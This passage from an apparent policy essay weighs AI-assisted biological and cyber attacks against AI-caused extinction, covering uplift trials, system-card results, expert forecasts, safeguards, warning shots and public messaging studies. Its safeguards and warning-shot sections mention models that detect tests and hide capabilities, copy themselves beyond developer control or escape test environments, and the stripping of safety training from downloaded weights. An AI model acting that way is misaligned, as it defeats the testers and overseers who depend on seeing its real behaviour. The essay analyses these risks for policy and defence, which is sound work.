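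However, the notebooks showed that many people had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, and had then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made a final attempt that could have worked. Since 12 succeeded, the success rate at the hands-on stage was as high as 41%, not 21%. If good advice had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. But it suggests that better models could raise the success rate considerably without improving anyone's laboratory skills.

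### What newer models can do

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to what novices could do now, though nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with current models.

Time is a bigger obstacle to trials like Active Site's than money. The trial took four people more than a year, and AI companies now release several new models in that time. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, within the range of what researchers have spent on leading sets of biology questions.

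The newest trial is far smaller and graded only written plans. In Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices "material bio uplift", though it says that the study isn't statistically significant and that one participant's result was a significant outlier. The design supports that conclusion poorly because everyone in the trial used a model. The results can suggest which model helps more, but not how much more either helps than a search engine alone. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

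Anthropic's recent system cards, the reports that accompany its new models, are less reassuring. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

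In its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it can't be fully confident that the model reaches CB-1 but treats it as though it does. With filters and other safeguards in place, Anthropic calls the remaining risk "low, but still not negligible". It concludes that the model doesn't reach CB-2.

| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about practical virology | 58% | Average expert, 22% |
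| Two long design tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Anthropic's mark for notable ability, 0.80 |
| Biology experts' rating of the help they got | Median of 2 out of 4 | World-leading expert, 4 |

The model answered questions very well but was less effective when people worked with it. Anthropic staff with scientific training used it to plan an attack with a new or enhanced agent, and graders rated the plans only marginally feasible. The model sometimes presented guesses as figures or got quantities wrong by a factor of ten. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their plans. A novice would therefore still be at a disadvantage, much as in the 2025 trial.

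Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reaches the same conclusions about both thresholds. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the technology writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results of a test in which specialists worked for 16 hours with Mythos 5.2, released in November. No team's plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders thought that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

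Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but asks what score would have counted as reaching it. The lack of a clear threshold is a serious gap. Amazon set a margin for its test, so outsiders could tell whether its model had failed, while CB-2 depends much more on judgement. MCNAIR, which reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, wants Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with outside organisations and to commission independent risk assessments.

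The CB-1 decision affects who can use a model and with what safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, but organisations must apply for access to Mythos. OpenAI warned in April 2025 that its own models were approaching a similar level. A company can enforce these safeguards and access limits only on models it runs itself, since anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safety training.

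### Materials, skill and motive

Sceptics doubt that a chatbot could turn an ordinary person into a bioterrorist, however well it answers questions. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who compiled an oral history of the American and Soviet weapons programmes, thinks many people wrongly think of biological weapons as if they were nuclear ones. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she explains that most of the technology also has peaceful uses, so anyone can buy it. If access to technology were the main barrier, biological weapons would be common.

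On this view, the barrier is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. Olvera says in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory workers learn delicate procedures from mentors and come to rely on muscle memory and their senses. Researchers at the University of Cambridge add that even a good design needs repeated testing in the real world, and call the move from computer to laboratory "a significant pinch point".

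An attacker can still fail for lack of materials, even if ordinary equipment is easy to buy. Al-Qaeda's first scientist never obtained a strain that causes disease, and better instructions wouldn't have supplied one. The participants in the Active Site trial didn't face this problem.

Few people seem to want such a weapon, either. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* discusses why biological attacks are so rare and argues that public debate makes them seem more imminent than practitioners believe. It says that the people who understand the danger best mostly work in laboratories and government and don't write about it publicly, while advocacy groups have a motive to stress the worst cases. It also acknowledges that economic upheaval could lead more people to want to attack, and that automated laboratories could reduce the skill an attack requires.

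The Belfer Center replies that language models can now replace some of the knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire. An 80,000 Hours interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange goes further, with a chapter on "the end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier". His examples include viruses that scientists designed with AI. These viruses infect only bacteria, and some worked better than the best natural ones. But experts made and tested them, so they are weak evidence about what a novice could do.

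The Active Site trial offers better evidence for the reply. Biologists usually learn from a mentor how to keep cells alive, and Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find it hard. Yet 55% of the people with only the internet succeeded, as did 69% of those with language models. Some tacit skills are evidently easier to learn than sceptics suppose. More than nine out of ten participants still could not complete the whole sequence, although Rodriguez and colleagues have shown that this was partly due to bad advice.

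Both sides may also be paying too much attention to novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, points out that different attackers would gain different things:

- A lone attacker gains information and help with mistakes but still has to do the work alone.
- An organised group can share out the work and turn better information into real ability.
- An insider at a laboratory can get around checks that would stop an outsider.
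- A state gains less in relative terms, because it already has experts, but a small improvement to a large programme could matter more.

Al-Qaeda's second scientist had a degree, a laboratory and the support of an organisation. A trial of complete beginners might underestimate how much a model would help someone like him.

Attackers are rare, which is reassuring about the present risk, but the risk could grow even if they stay rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups a year try to start an epidemic and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The yearly risk is about 0.1%. If models raised each group's chance to 1 in 2,000, the yearly risk would rise to about 0.5% with the same number of groups.

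### Experts' estimates of an epidemic

Nobody can observe the yearly risk of an event this rare, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study from the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters on the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities.

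*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* listed, among other abilities, matching a top team of virologists on a test of practical problem-solving. Models may well have done this already, since Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice as high as the average expert on a test of this kind. The higher estimate may therefore be closer to what those experts would say about today's models.

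The study also examined how safeguards would change the risk. Safeguards would have to prevent four out of five such epidemics to bring the risk from 1.5% back down to 0.3%. Preventing half would leave it at 0.75%, still more than double the original estimate. A company's filters alone would be unlikely to prevent four out of five if attackers could switch to a downloadable model, which is a reason to add safeguards outside the model, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

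A 1.5% chance of 100,000 deaths comes to 1,500 expected deaths a year, compared with 300 at the original estimate. The figure is useful for comparing this risk with others, but it hides a lot:

- In about 98 or 99 years out of 100, nobody would die in such an epidemic.
- 100,000 deaths is the minimum. If a typical epidemic of this kind killed five million people, the figure would be 75,000 a year.
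- The risk accumulates. At 1.5% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic within ten years is about 14%, compared with 3% at the original estimate.
- A median hides disagreement among the forecasters.

A later survey shows how wide that disagreement is. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 people before and after they learned the results of the Active Site trial. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. They estimated the chance that humans would deliberately or accidentally cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

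The same people had expected 27% of novices with models to complete the core laboratory tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists did worst, with a median guess of 40%, while superforecasters guessed 16%. These errors justify some caution about the 2025 study, which relied mainly on similar experts, although predicting a laboratory trial isn't the same as predicting an epidemic.

After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that a later trial had found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median rose to 0.7%. Forecasters evidently thought that laboratory skill mattered but that an attacker would also need other things, which fits the sceptics' points about materials and motive.

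The median forecaster expected only 7% of novices with models to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts came before the reanalysis of the chat logs, which suggests that a repeat with current models could produce a larger increase.

### From a compromised network to mass deaths

A cyberattack kills people only by stopping or damaging something they depend on. An intruder would have to get from an office network to the machines that run a power grid, water system or hospital, disable them, and keep them disabled until backups ran out and people began to die. The evidence that language models could help is strong for the break-in, since OpenAI already rates its Astra model as able to attack many well-protected systems, but it is weaker for each later step. Hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, but engineers restored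 it within hours and there were no known deaths. After a winter storm left millions of Texans without power in February 2021, some for days, the state counted 246 deaths, most from the cold. An attack that caused a similar blackout in similar weather could plausibly kill hundreds. To kill many thousands, attackers would probably have to keep several essential services down for weeks despite engineers' efforts to restore them, which nobody has yet done with or without AI.

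## Whether preventing mass-casualty events also guards against extinction

Some safeguards work against both an engineered epidemic and human extinction, but others work mainly against one. This is a large part of why it matters which of the two a company or legislature names.

### Comparing the losses by expected deaths

Expected deaths offer one way to compare a likelier loss with a larger one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an LLM-enabled epidemic killing 100,000 people has a 1% chance of happening each year, and that AI has a 0.01% chance each year of killing all 8.2 billion people:

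- Epidemic: 1% × 100,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year
- Extinction: 0.01% × 8.2 billion = 820,000 expected deaths a year

The expected loss from extinction is 820 times greater than that from a mass-casualty event, even though extinction is 100 times less likely. The two expected losses would be equal if the yearly chance of extinction were about 1 in 8 million.

This doesn't settle which loss should come first, because the result depends on the probability of extinction, which nobody can measure. The 1% for the epidemic is invented, but it is close to what experts have forecast. Experts don't agree on a figure for extinction. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reports that Hinton sees "a significant chance" that AI will exterminate humanity, while Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate the chance. A sceptic who put it at 1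 in 100 million a year would get 82 expected deaths a year, and the epidemic would rank first.

People also disagree about whether to rank losses by expected deaths. Loi and colleagues object when the probability is only somebody's opinion. Others think, for Parfit's reasons, that expected deaths understate how bad extinction would be.

The comparison also leaves out how much anyone can reduce each risk. Suppose $100 million would halve the risk of the epidemic and so prevent 500 expected deaths a year. The same money would prevent as many expected deaths if it cut the risk of extinction by about one part in 1,600. No funder could tell whether such a small reduction had happened, even if it sounds easy to achieve.

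### Which safeguards prevent which loss

The table below compares seven safeguards. The last column concerns an AI that keeps acting on its own, since both RAND and its critics think extinction would require such an AI.

| Safeguard | Attack with a model's help | Extinction by an AI acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and misuse monitoring | Strong | Weak |
| Screening of DNA orders | Strong for some biological attacks | Covers one route |
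| Security of model weights | Strong, except for downloadable models | Useful |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Strong | Useful, but needs different tests |
| Incident reporting | Useful | Useful only for early failures |
| Research on AI systems' goals | Mixed | Strong, if it succeeds |
| Limits on development | Strong for future models | Strong |

Refusals and misuse monitoring stop people who ask a model for help causing harm, but an AI pursuing its own aims wouldn't need to ask. Monitoring protects against such an AI a little better than refusals do, because a company that records what its AI agents do may notice one doing something nobody requested.

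**Screening of DNA orders** means that DNA manufacturers check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous organism. *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, treats screening as a barrier to obtaining materials. Screening works whichever model the attacker used, and it would also hinder an AI that ordered DNA through a human helper. But it doesn't prevent attacks that don't involve DNA, and an AI that had taken control of the suppliers could switch it off.

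**Security of model weights** matters because a thief can remove a stolen model's safety training and run it without monitoring. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, note that this effectively puts the thief in the position of the model's designer, and that the NSA, the CIA, Google and Microsoft have all had severe security breaches. The same protection could stop a model from copying itself to computers outside its developer's control. However, an AI that writes much of the company's code is already inside, so a company that guards only against outsiders could miss the danger of the AI copying itself out.

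Dangerous-capability tests for mass-casualty events and for extinction can share staff, computers and rules about when to delay a release. But a biological test measures how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, while a test for loss of control measures whether the model can avoid monitoring or resist shutdown, so a model could pass one and fail the other. Testers also have to worry that a model will recognise the test and hide what it can do, which matters most when they are testing whether the model would work against them.

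Incident reporting helps investigators find causes and prevent repeats, though *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that inconsistent definitions make incidents hard to compare. A European rule for banks' computer failures, described in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), offers a partial remedy by counting related incidents together if they share a root cause. A similar rule for AI might cover the ten hypothetical gas attacks that California's definition misses.

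Reporting AI failures can help prevent extinction only if smaller failures come first and people understand them, because nobody would be left to report extinction itself. *Will there be warning shots?*, an essay on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, questions whether people would understand them. Air crash investigators can usually trace an accident to particular parts and decisions, but when an AI misbehaves, its developer typically retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning exactly what went wrong.

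Alignment research, which studies AI systems' goals, addresses extinction most directly, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that it could make deliberate misuse worse. They reason that nobody can reliably use an uncontrollable AI to carry out a plan, but a dictator or a terrorist could use a controllable one. They see the same risk in making an AI accept correction, because the person correcting it may have bad intentions. They point out that the researchers who introduced constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles, admitted that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

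This is a serious worry about very capable future systems, although Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call it speculative. It is less persuasive for today's chatbots, because companies will train them to be useful anyway, and training them to refuse a terrorist is itself a form of alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend more work on making models resistant to trickery, on containing models whose goals may be bad, and especially on good governance, all of which would help against both losses.

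**Limits on development** guard against both mass-casualty events and extinction, because a model that nobody builds can't help an attacker or escape human control. But they don't affect models that people have already downloaded, and a ban on superintelligence alone would still allow models good enough to help make a pathogen.

### Overlap, and rivalry for money and attention

Experts think many of these measures are broadly useful. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 specialists to rate 27 measures against four risks: disruption of critical services, damage to democracy, CBRN weapons and discrimination. Between 70% and 91% agreed, depending on the risk, that sharing reports of incidents and security threats would be effective. Agreement ranged from 62% to 87% for outside audits before release, and from 51% to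 84% for filters.

The survey is good evidence that one set of measures could serve people with different worries. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because loss of control wasn't one of the four risks it covered. The ratings also assume that companies would carry out each measure well under competent regulators.

*The cruel trade-off between AI misuse and AI x-risk concerns*, an online essay, reaches a similar conclusion with one large exception. It says that audits, licensing, controls on computing power and resistance to trickery all help against both misuse and accidents, but that the two concerns conflict over how fast to build AI. A company that mainly fears misuse, and considers itself more responsible than its rivals, has a reason to build the most powerful AI first. Somebody who fears losing control of that AI would see a race as one of the worst things that could happen.

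This conflict also arises in practice. According to Kennedy, Anthropic argues for continuing to develop AI partly because it fears China will get there first. Kennedy also reports that Hinton isn't convinced and would rather slow everyone down. But naming a terrorist attack as a loss to prevent doesn't commit anyone to racing. A government that fears such an attack could restrict everyone's most capable biological models, including those of its own companies.

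It is harder to keep the two goals from competing for money. Chin cites one work that recommends making the study of superintelligence catastrophes a significant research priority, and another that recommends directing resources first to less capable systems. A contributor to the online discussion *AI bio cannot be half of AI catastrophe risk, right?* argues that biological misuse poses no existential risk in the near term, because making a weapon much worse than past diseases is very hard. A donor who accepted this and cared only about extinction would give little to DNA screening, while one who cared about any attack killing thousands might give a great deal.

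The two causes compete less for people, since a virologist who tests models can't easily switch to studying the models' goals. They do compete for politicians' time, which is part of Soares's complaint about using bioweapons as a stand-in for superintelligence. A briefing could cover both in half an hour if the speaker explained which safeguards address which danger. Otherwise an official might fund DNA screening and believe the government had dealt with superintelligence.

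### Whether a smaller disaster would make governments act

Some people think a mass-casualty event could help prevent extinction by frightening governments into action. In AI governance, people call such an event a warning shot. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an online essay, argues that governments find it hard to justify strict rules against a danger nobody has seen. After an incident, campaigners can ask them to respond to a failure that has happened rather than one that might, and even a pause in development might become open to discussion.

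Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI* that Hinton expects an attack on energy systems by the end of 2027 that may make people "really pay attention". In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell recalls the head of an AI company saying privately that a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case, because it "would get governments to regulate".

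*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* says that hoping for a disaster is callous, and that people will see an event as a warning only if they already understand what it might mean. Past disasters support the second point. In *The first big AI disaster is yet to happen*, Goedecke describes an 1842 train fire near Paris that killed at least 50 passengers. French railways then stopped locking passengers into their carriages, which was a sensible response to the fire but did nothing to prevent collisions.

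The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, compares several disasters and alarms by whether they led to international agreements.

| Event | International response | What helped or got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island reactor accident, 1979 | No treaty, though the United States reformed its own rules | The harm didn't cross borders |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | A binding treaty in 1987 | Industry had profitable substitutes for the chemicals |
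| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two binding conventions within five months | Fallout crossed borders, and an international nuclear agency already existed |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | Calls for better coordination, but no new treaty | Calls for preparedness produced no binding commitments |
| COVID-19 | A pandemic treaty in 2025, without the United States | Countries disputed the virus's origin and put their own needs first |

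From these and other cases, the newsletter concludes that governments are most likely to agree when the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, a trusted institution exists, a solution is ready and the politics are favourable. Several of these conditions are currently missing for AI. No international AI body has the nuclear agency's combination of expertise and trust, and the cause of an AI disaster may be hard to establish.

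Even Chernobyl is a weaker precedent than people who cite it tend to suggest. The two conventions that followed it covered warning other countries about an accident and helping afterwards, but didn't restrict building reactors. Italy closed its nuclear plants after a referendum in 1987, so a disaster can lead a country to give up a technology. But most countries with reactors kept running them, and a halt to superintelligence would have to include every country able to build it.

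COVID-19 is even more discouraging. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an online essay from 2026, puts the pandemic's toll at 15 to 35 million extra deaths and says that societies have since taken surprisingly few precautions, such as stockpiling protective equipment and cleaning indoor air. The If Anyone Builds It essay says that experiments that make viruses more dangerous were continuing largely unhindered in August 2025, even though nobody had ruled out a laboratory accident as the pandemic's cause. If millions of deaths didn't produce firm rules about dangerous viruses, another disaster is unlikely to produce firm rules about AI unless AI's role in it is much clearer.

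Governments may also respond only to the kind of disaster that has happened. Suppose a terrorist uses a chatbot to make a pathogen that kills a million people. Investigators might never find out that AI was involved, particularly if the attacker used a downloaded model. If they did find out, the obvious remedies would be better filters, DNA screening and faster vaccines. These might save many lives in the next epidemic but do almost nothing about an AI that nobody can shut down. AI companies could also argue, as *If Anyone Builds It* predicts, that the real danger was the wrong people having AI and that the world needs more capable AI to defend itself.

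Events in 2026 fit this pattern fairly well. IAPP's *AI risks are here* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI, after AI's ability to find software flaws had drawn governments' attention. The order shows that a government can act before a disaster, but it addressed a danger that models had just demonstrated. In July, an incident involving OpenAI prompted new calls for regulation, and a researcher told Common Dreams it was "a quintessential warning shot". Governments may learn more about loss of control from incidents in which AI agents break out of their test environments than from a far deadlier attack by a person, such as a chatbot-assisted bombing, because an escape is closer to the extinction scenario.

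A government may also respond to a disaster by acting against something that didn't cause it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States invaded Iraq, which had not carried them out, because some officials already wanted to remove its government. The If Anyone Builds It essay uses this example to argue that officials could turn a small AI disaster into a ban on superintelligence, but only if they had prepared for it. The example also suggests that a government in a hurry may adopt whatever plan is available, even if it is a poor one.

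Others think governments could act without a disaster. *Warning shots*, another online essay, argues that politicians will take AI seriously once they realise it could kill them too. It compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before the first explosion. But governments acted on that understanding by racing to build the bomb. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament but couldn't agree on how to do it.

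Sceptics might not change their minds much after a disaster either. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, an online discussion, cites a study which found that sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25% after a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage. Across 8.2 billion people, that increase amounts to about 12 million more expected deaths. Whether it would move sceptics to act depends partly on whether they rank losses by expected deaths.

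The same discussion suggests that governments agree in advance which events would oblige them to act. For example, if an AI system copied itself beyond its developer's control, the agreement could require every member country to suspend training of more capable models until investigators had reported. A separate trigger for an LLM-enabled attack could require tighter limits on access to biological models. The agreement would have to define each trigger precisely, since governments could argue for weeks about whether "severe harm" had occurred.

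## How the public and lawmakers respond to different named harms

Even a precise list of losses achieves little unless voters or lawmakers care enough to act on it. The wording can affect how much they care, because people judge the same danger differently depending on how it is described.

### Naming a cause makes it seem likelier

People usually think an event is more likely when someone lists the ways it could happen, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. In a 1994 paper, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported asking Stanford students to estimate the share of US deaths due to different causes. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole put them at 58% on average. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%. The longer list covered the same deaths, but it reminded people of causes they had overlooked.

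About 92% of American deaths were natural, so the list brought the estimate closer to the truth. For unnatural deaths, such as accidents and murders, the list raised the estimate from 32% to 53%, further from the true figure of about 8%. Naming causes can therefore correct people's neglect of a danger or lead them to exaggerate it, depending on whether they were underestimating it to begin with.

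People also tend to underestimate causes that a list leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, including a branch for all other problems. When they removed several of the main branches, the share people assigned to "other" should have risen from about 8% to 47% to cover the missing causes, but it rose only to 14%. A safety policy that names pathogens and cyberattacks and then adds "other severe harms" will probably lead readers to underestimate the harms it doesn't name.

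Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions*, found a similar effect when people put a price on protection. They asked people to imagine a flight to London and say how much they would pay for $100,000 of life insurance. Different people priced different policies:

| Policy pays for death from | Average price offered |
|---|---|
| Any act of terrorism | $14.12 |
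| Mechanical failure unrelated to terrorism | $10.31 |
| Any reason | $12.03 |

A policy that pays out for any reason also covers terrorism, so it can't be worth less than a policy for terrorism alone. The gap of about $2 is small, but the amounts people said they would pay for the two narrow policies added up to $24.43, about twice as much as for the broad policy that covered both. The purchases were hypothetical, but Johnson and colleagues also gave examples from insurance markets suggesting that real buyers make the same mistakes.

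"Terrorism" probably made people think of a bombed aircraft, especially so soon after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, while "any reason" brought nothing specific to mind. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic.

People can also ignore an unlikely danger. *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012) describes a laboratory experiment in which many people offered nothing for insurance, apparently because they treated a small chance of loss as zero. It adds that before the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in India, chemical companies thought such an accident too unlikely to consider.

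*Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2012) explains that property insurers once covered only the causes named in a contract, but gradually moved to covering everything except named exclusions. Terrorism wasn't excluded, so before September 2001 insurers typically covered it without adjusting their premiums or reserves. The general wording protected customers against a danger few people had in mind, as supporters of general wording hope a broad law would, but it also let insurers take on an enormous risk without noticing.

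The same could happen with a budget for AI safety. If one committee had to fund protection against "terrorist attacks using AI" and another against "all catastrophic AI risks", the first might well offer more. A committee that saw both requests together would probably notice the inconsistency, so a government can reduce the distortion by presenting named attacks beside the wider category.

### What moves the public to act

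Campaigners want to know which harms will make people sign petitions or write to politicians. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the strongest and weakest of four randomly chosen messages.

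Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall. They came last or second to last in most demographic groups, and fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's abstract slightly overstates the result when it says they did worst "across all demographics".

Weapons of mass destruction got "modest engagement" and apparently came third, since people were more likely to pick the other three themes as least persuasive. The theme appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about world events raised its score. They discuss the theme only as a whole, so their results don't show whether an example about a terrorist using a chatbot would persuade people more or less than, for example, one about a nuclear missile.

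Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why extinction does badly as a message: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, they find exponential growth hard to grasp, and they have no personal experience of anything like an AI takeover. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested these explanations for AI. If the explanations are right, a mass-casualty attack should be easier to communicate than extinction. An attack also reminds people of death, but they can imagine one without understanding exponential growth, and most have seen news reports of real attacks.

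This kind of test shows only which messages people prefer, not how many people any of them would move to act. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad message could sharply lower its average. For example, a line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality lowered the average for the whole mental health theme. Although jobs ranked first, people in focus groups rarely connected the danger to their own jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

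A randomised trial published in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, more directly tested willingness to act. In the trial, 3,467 British adults read about AI harms and then said what they would do. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index is probably relative, since the highest score is exactly 100, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence of willingness to act than a stated intention.

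Jobs ranked well below environmental harms in Britain but came first in the American test, perhaps partly because the American test had no environmental theme. A harm's rank depends on what researchers compare it with, so neither test gives a definitive list of what people care about.

The British trial also suggests that the harm people worry about most may not be the one they are most willing to act on. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that participants were most concerned about AI-enabled warfare, meaning weapons that operate without meaningful human oversight. The network concludes that warfare is therefore the harm most likely to prompt protests, but this doesn't follow, because participants were most willing to act on environmental harms. Someone who fears autonomous weapons may not know what to do about them, whereas someone living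 near a proposed data centre can go to a planning meeting.

Behaviour outside these tests shows a similar pattern. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is a little unfair because signing a petition takes much less effort than marching. But the petition also had a specific target and concerned a decision that local people could influence.

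### Tests that mention an attack

The experiment closest in subject to LLM-enabled attacks measured concern rather than willingness to act. Tabi Ward led it as an honours thesis, and *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* summarises the results. The researchers wrote two short stories about each of several AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. One story was about an individual victim and the other gave statistics. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI before and after.

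Every story raised concern, but those about an individual raised more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story described a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. This is encouraging for people who want to name attacks, though the comparison between risks isn't entirely fair. The nerve agent story was set in the future, so the researchers could invent more gripping details, while the others came from news reports.

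The result also complicates writing a list of losses, because "More than 1,000 people die in a single event" is the kind of statistic that moved people less. A developer needs the number to design a test, but a politician giving a speech would probably do better to describe one victim. The researchers warn that vividness can go too far, as it may have in the television series *Chernobyl*'s portrayal of nuclear power. The victim's story should also leave out details of the weapon because of the attention hazard.

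These are the main experiments, with what each can contribute to the dispute over naming attacks:

| Experiment | What it measured | Message about an attack or weapon | Result for that message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Which messages seemed most likely to prompt action | Weapons of mass destruction | Modest, apparently third of six themes |
| Social Change Lab | Willingness to act | AI-enabled warfare | Most concern, according to the Contentious Politics of AI Network |
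| Ward's experiment | Change in concern | AI-designed nerve agent | Most compelling story |
| Hoes and Gilardi (discussed below) | Ratings of AI's risks and benefits | No separate group for attacks | None |

Two of the four therefore included something close to a mass-casualty attack, and a third included military weapons. But none compared "an attack that a language model helps to carry out" with "catastrophic risk", which is the choice that companies and legislatures face. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Researchers could run one fairly easily by giving similar groups the same policy proposal with one phrase changed and counting how many people sign a petition for it.

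Two surveys show what people already fear about AI, but not whether different wording would lead them to support a law. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked 120 experts and 400 American voters how likely and how serious each of 18 risks would be, including terrorists with AI weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that both groups consider catastrophic risks unlikely. In the other survey, *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried people most out of 16 concerns.

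### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

People who want to deal with present harms first often argue that warnings about extinction distract from those harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and the rest British. Some participants read five news items about existential risks. Others read about immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated what AI might do.

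In the first and third experiments, the stories about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. People did not consistently become less worried about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms. People thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

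One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. Chance is the most likely explanation, since the three experiments tested dozens of hypotheses.

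This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people forget about bias or unemployment. It is weaker evidence about governments and charities, which have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments don't establish how such stories affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

The experiments also don't test whether naming mass-casualty attacks would distract people from extinction or present harms. That seems unlikely given these results, but attacks are easier to picture than extinction, so naming them might be more distracting.

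### ControlAI's 112 lawmakers

The public's poor response to warnings of extinction seems to conflict with what ControlAI reports from the British parliament. The group says it briefed over 150 lawmakers on extinction and superintelligence in little more than a year, and that 112 of them came to support its campaign for binding regulation. It also credits the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026.

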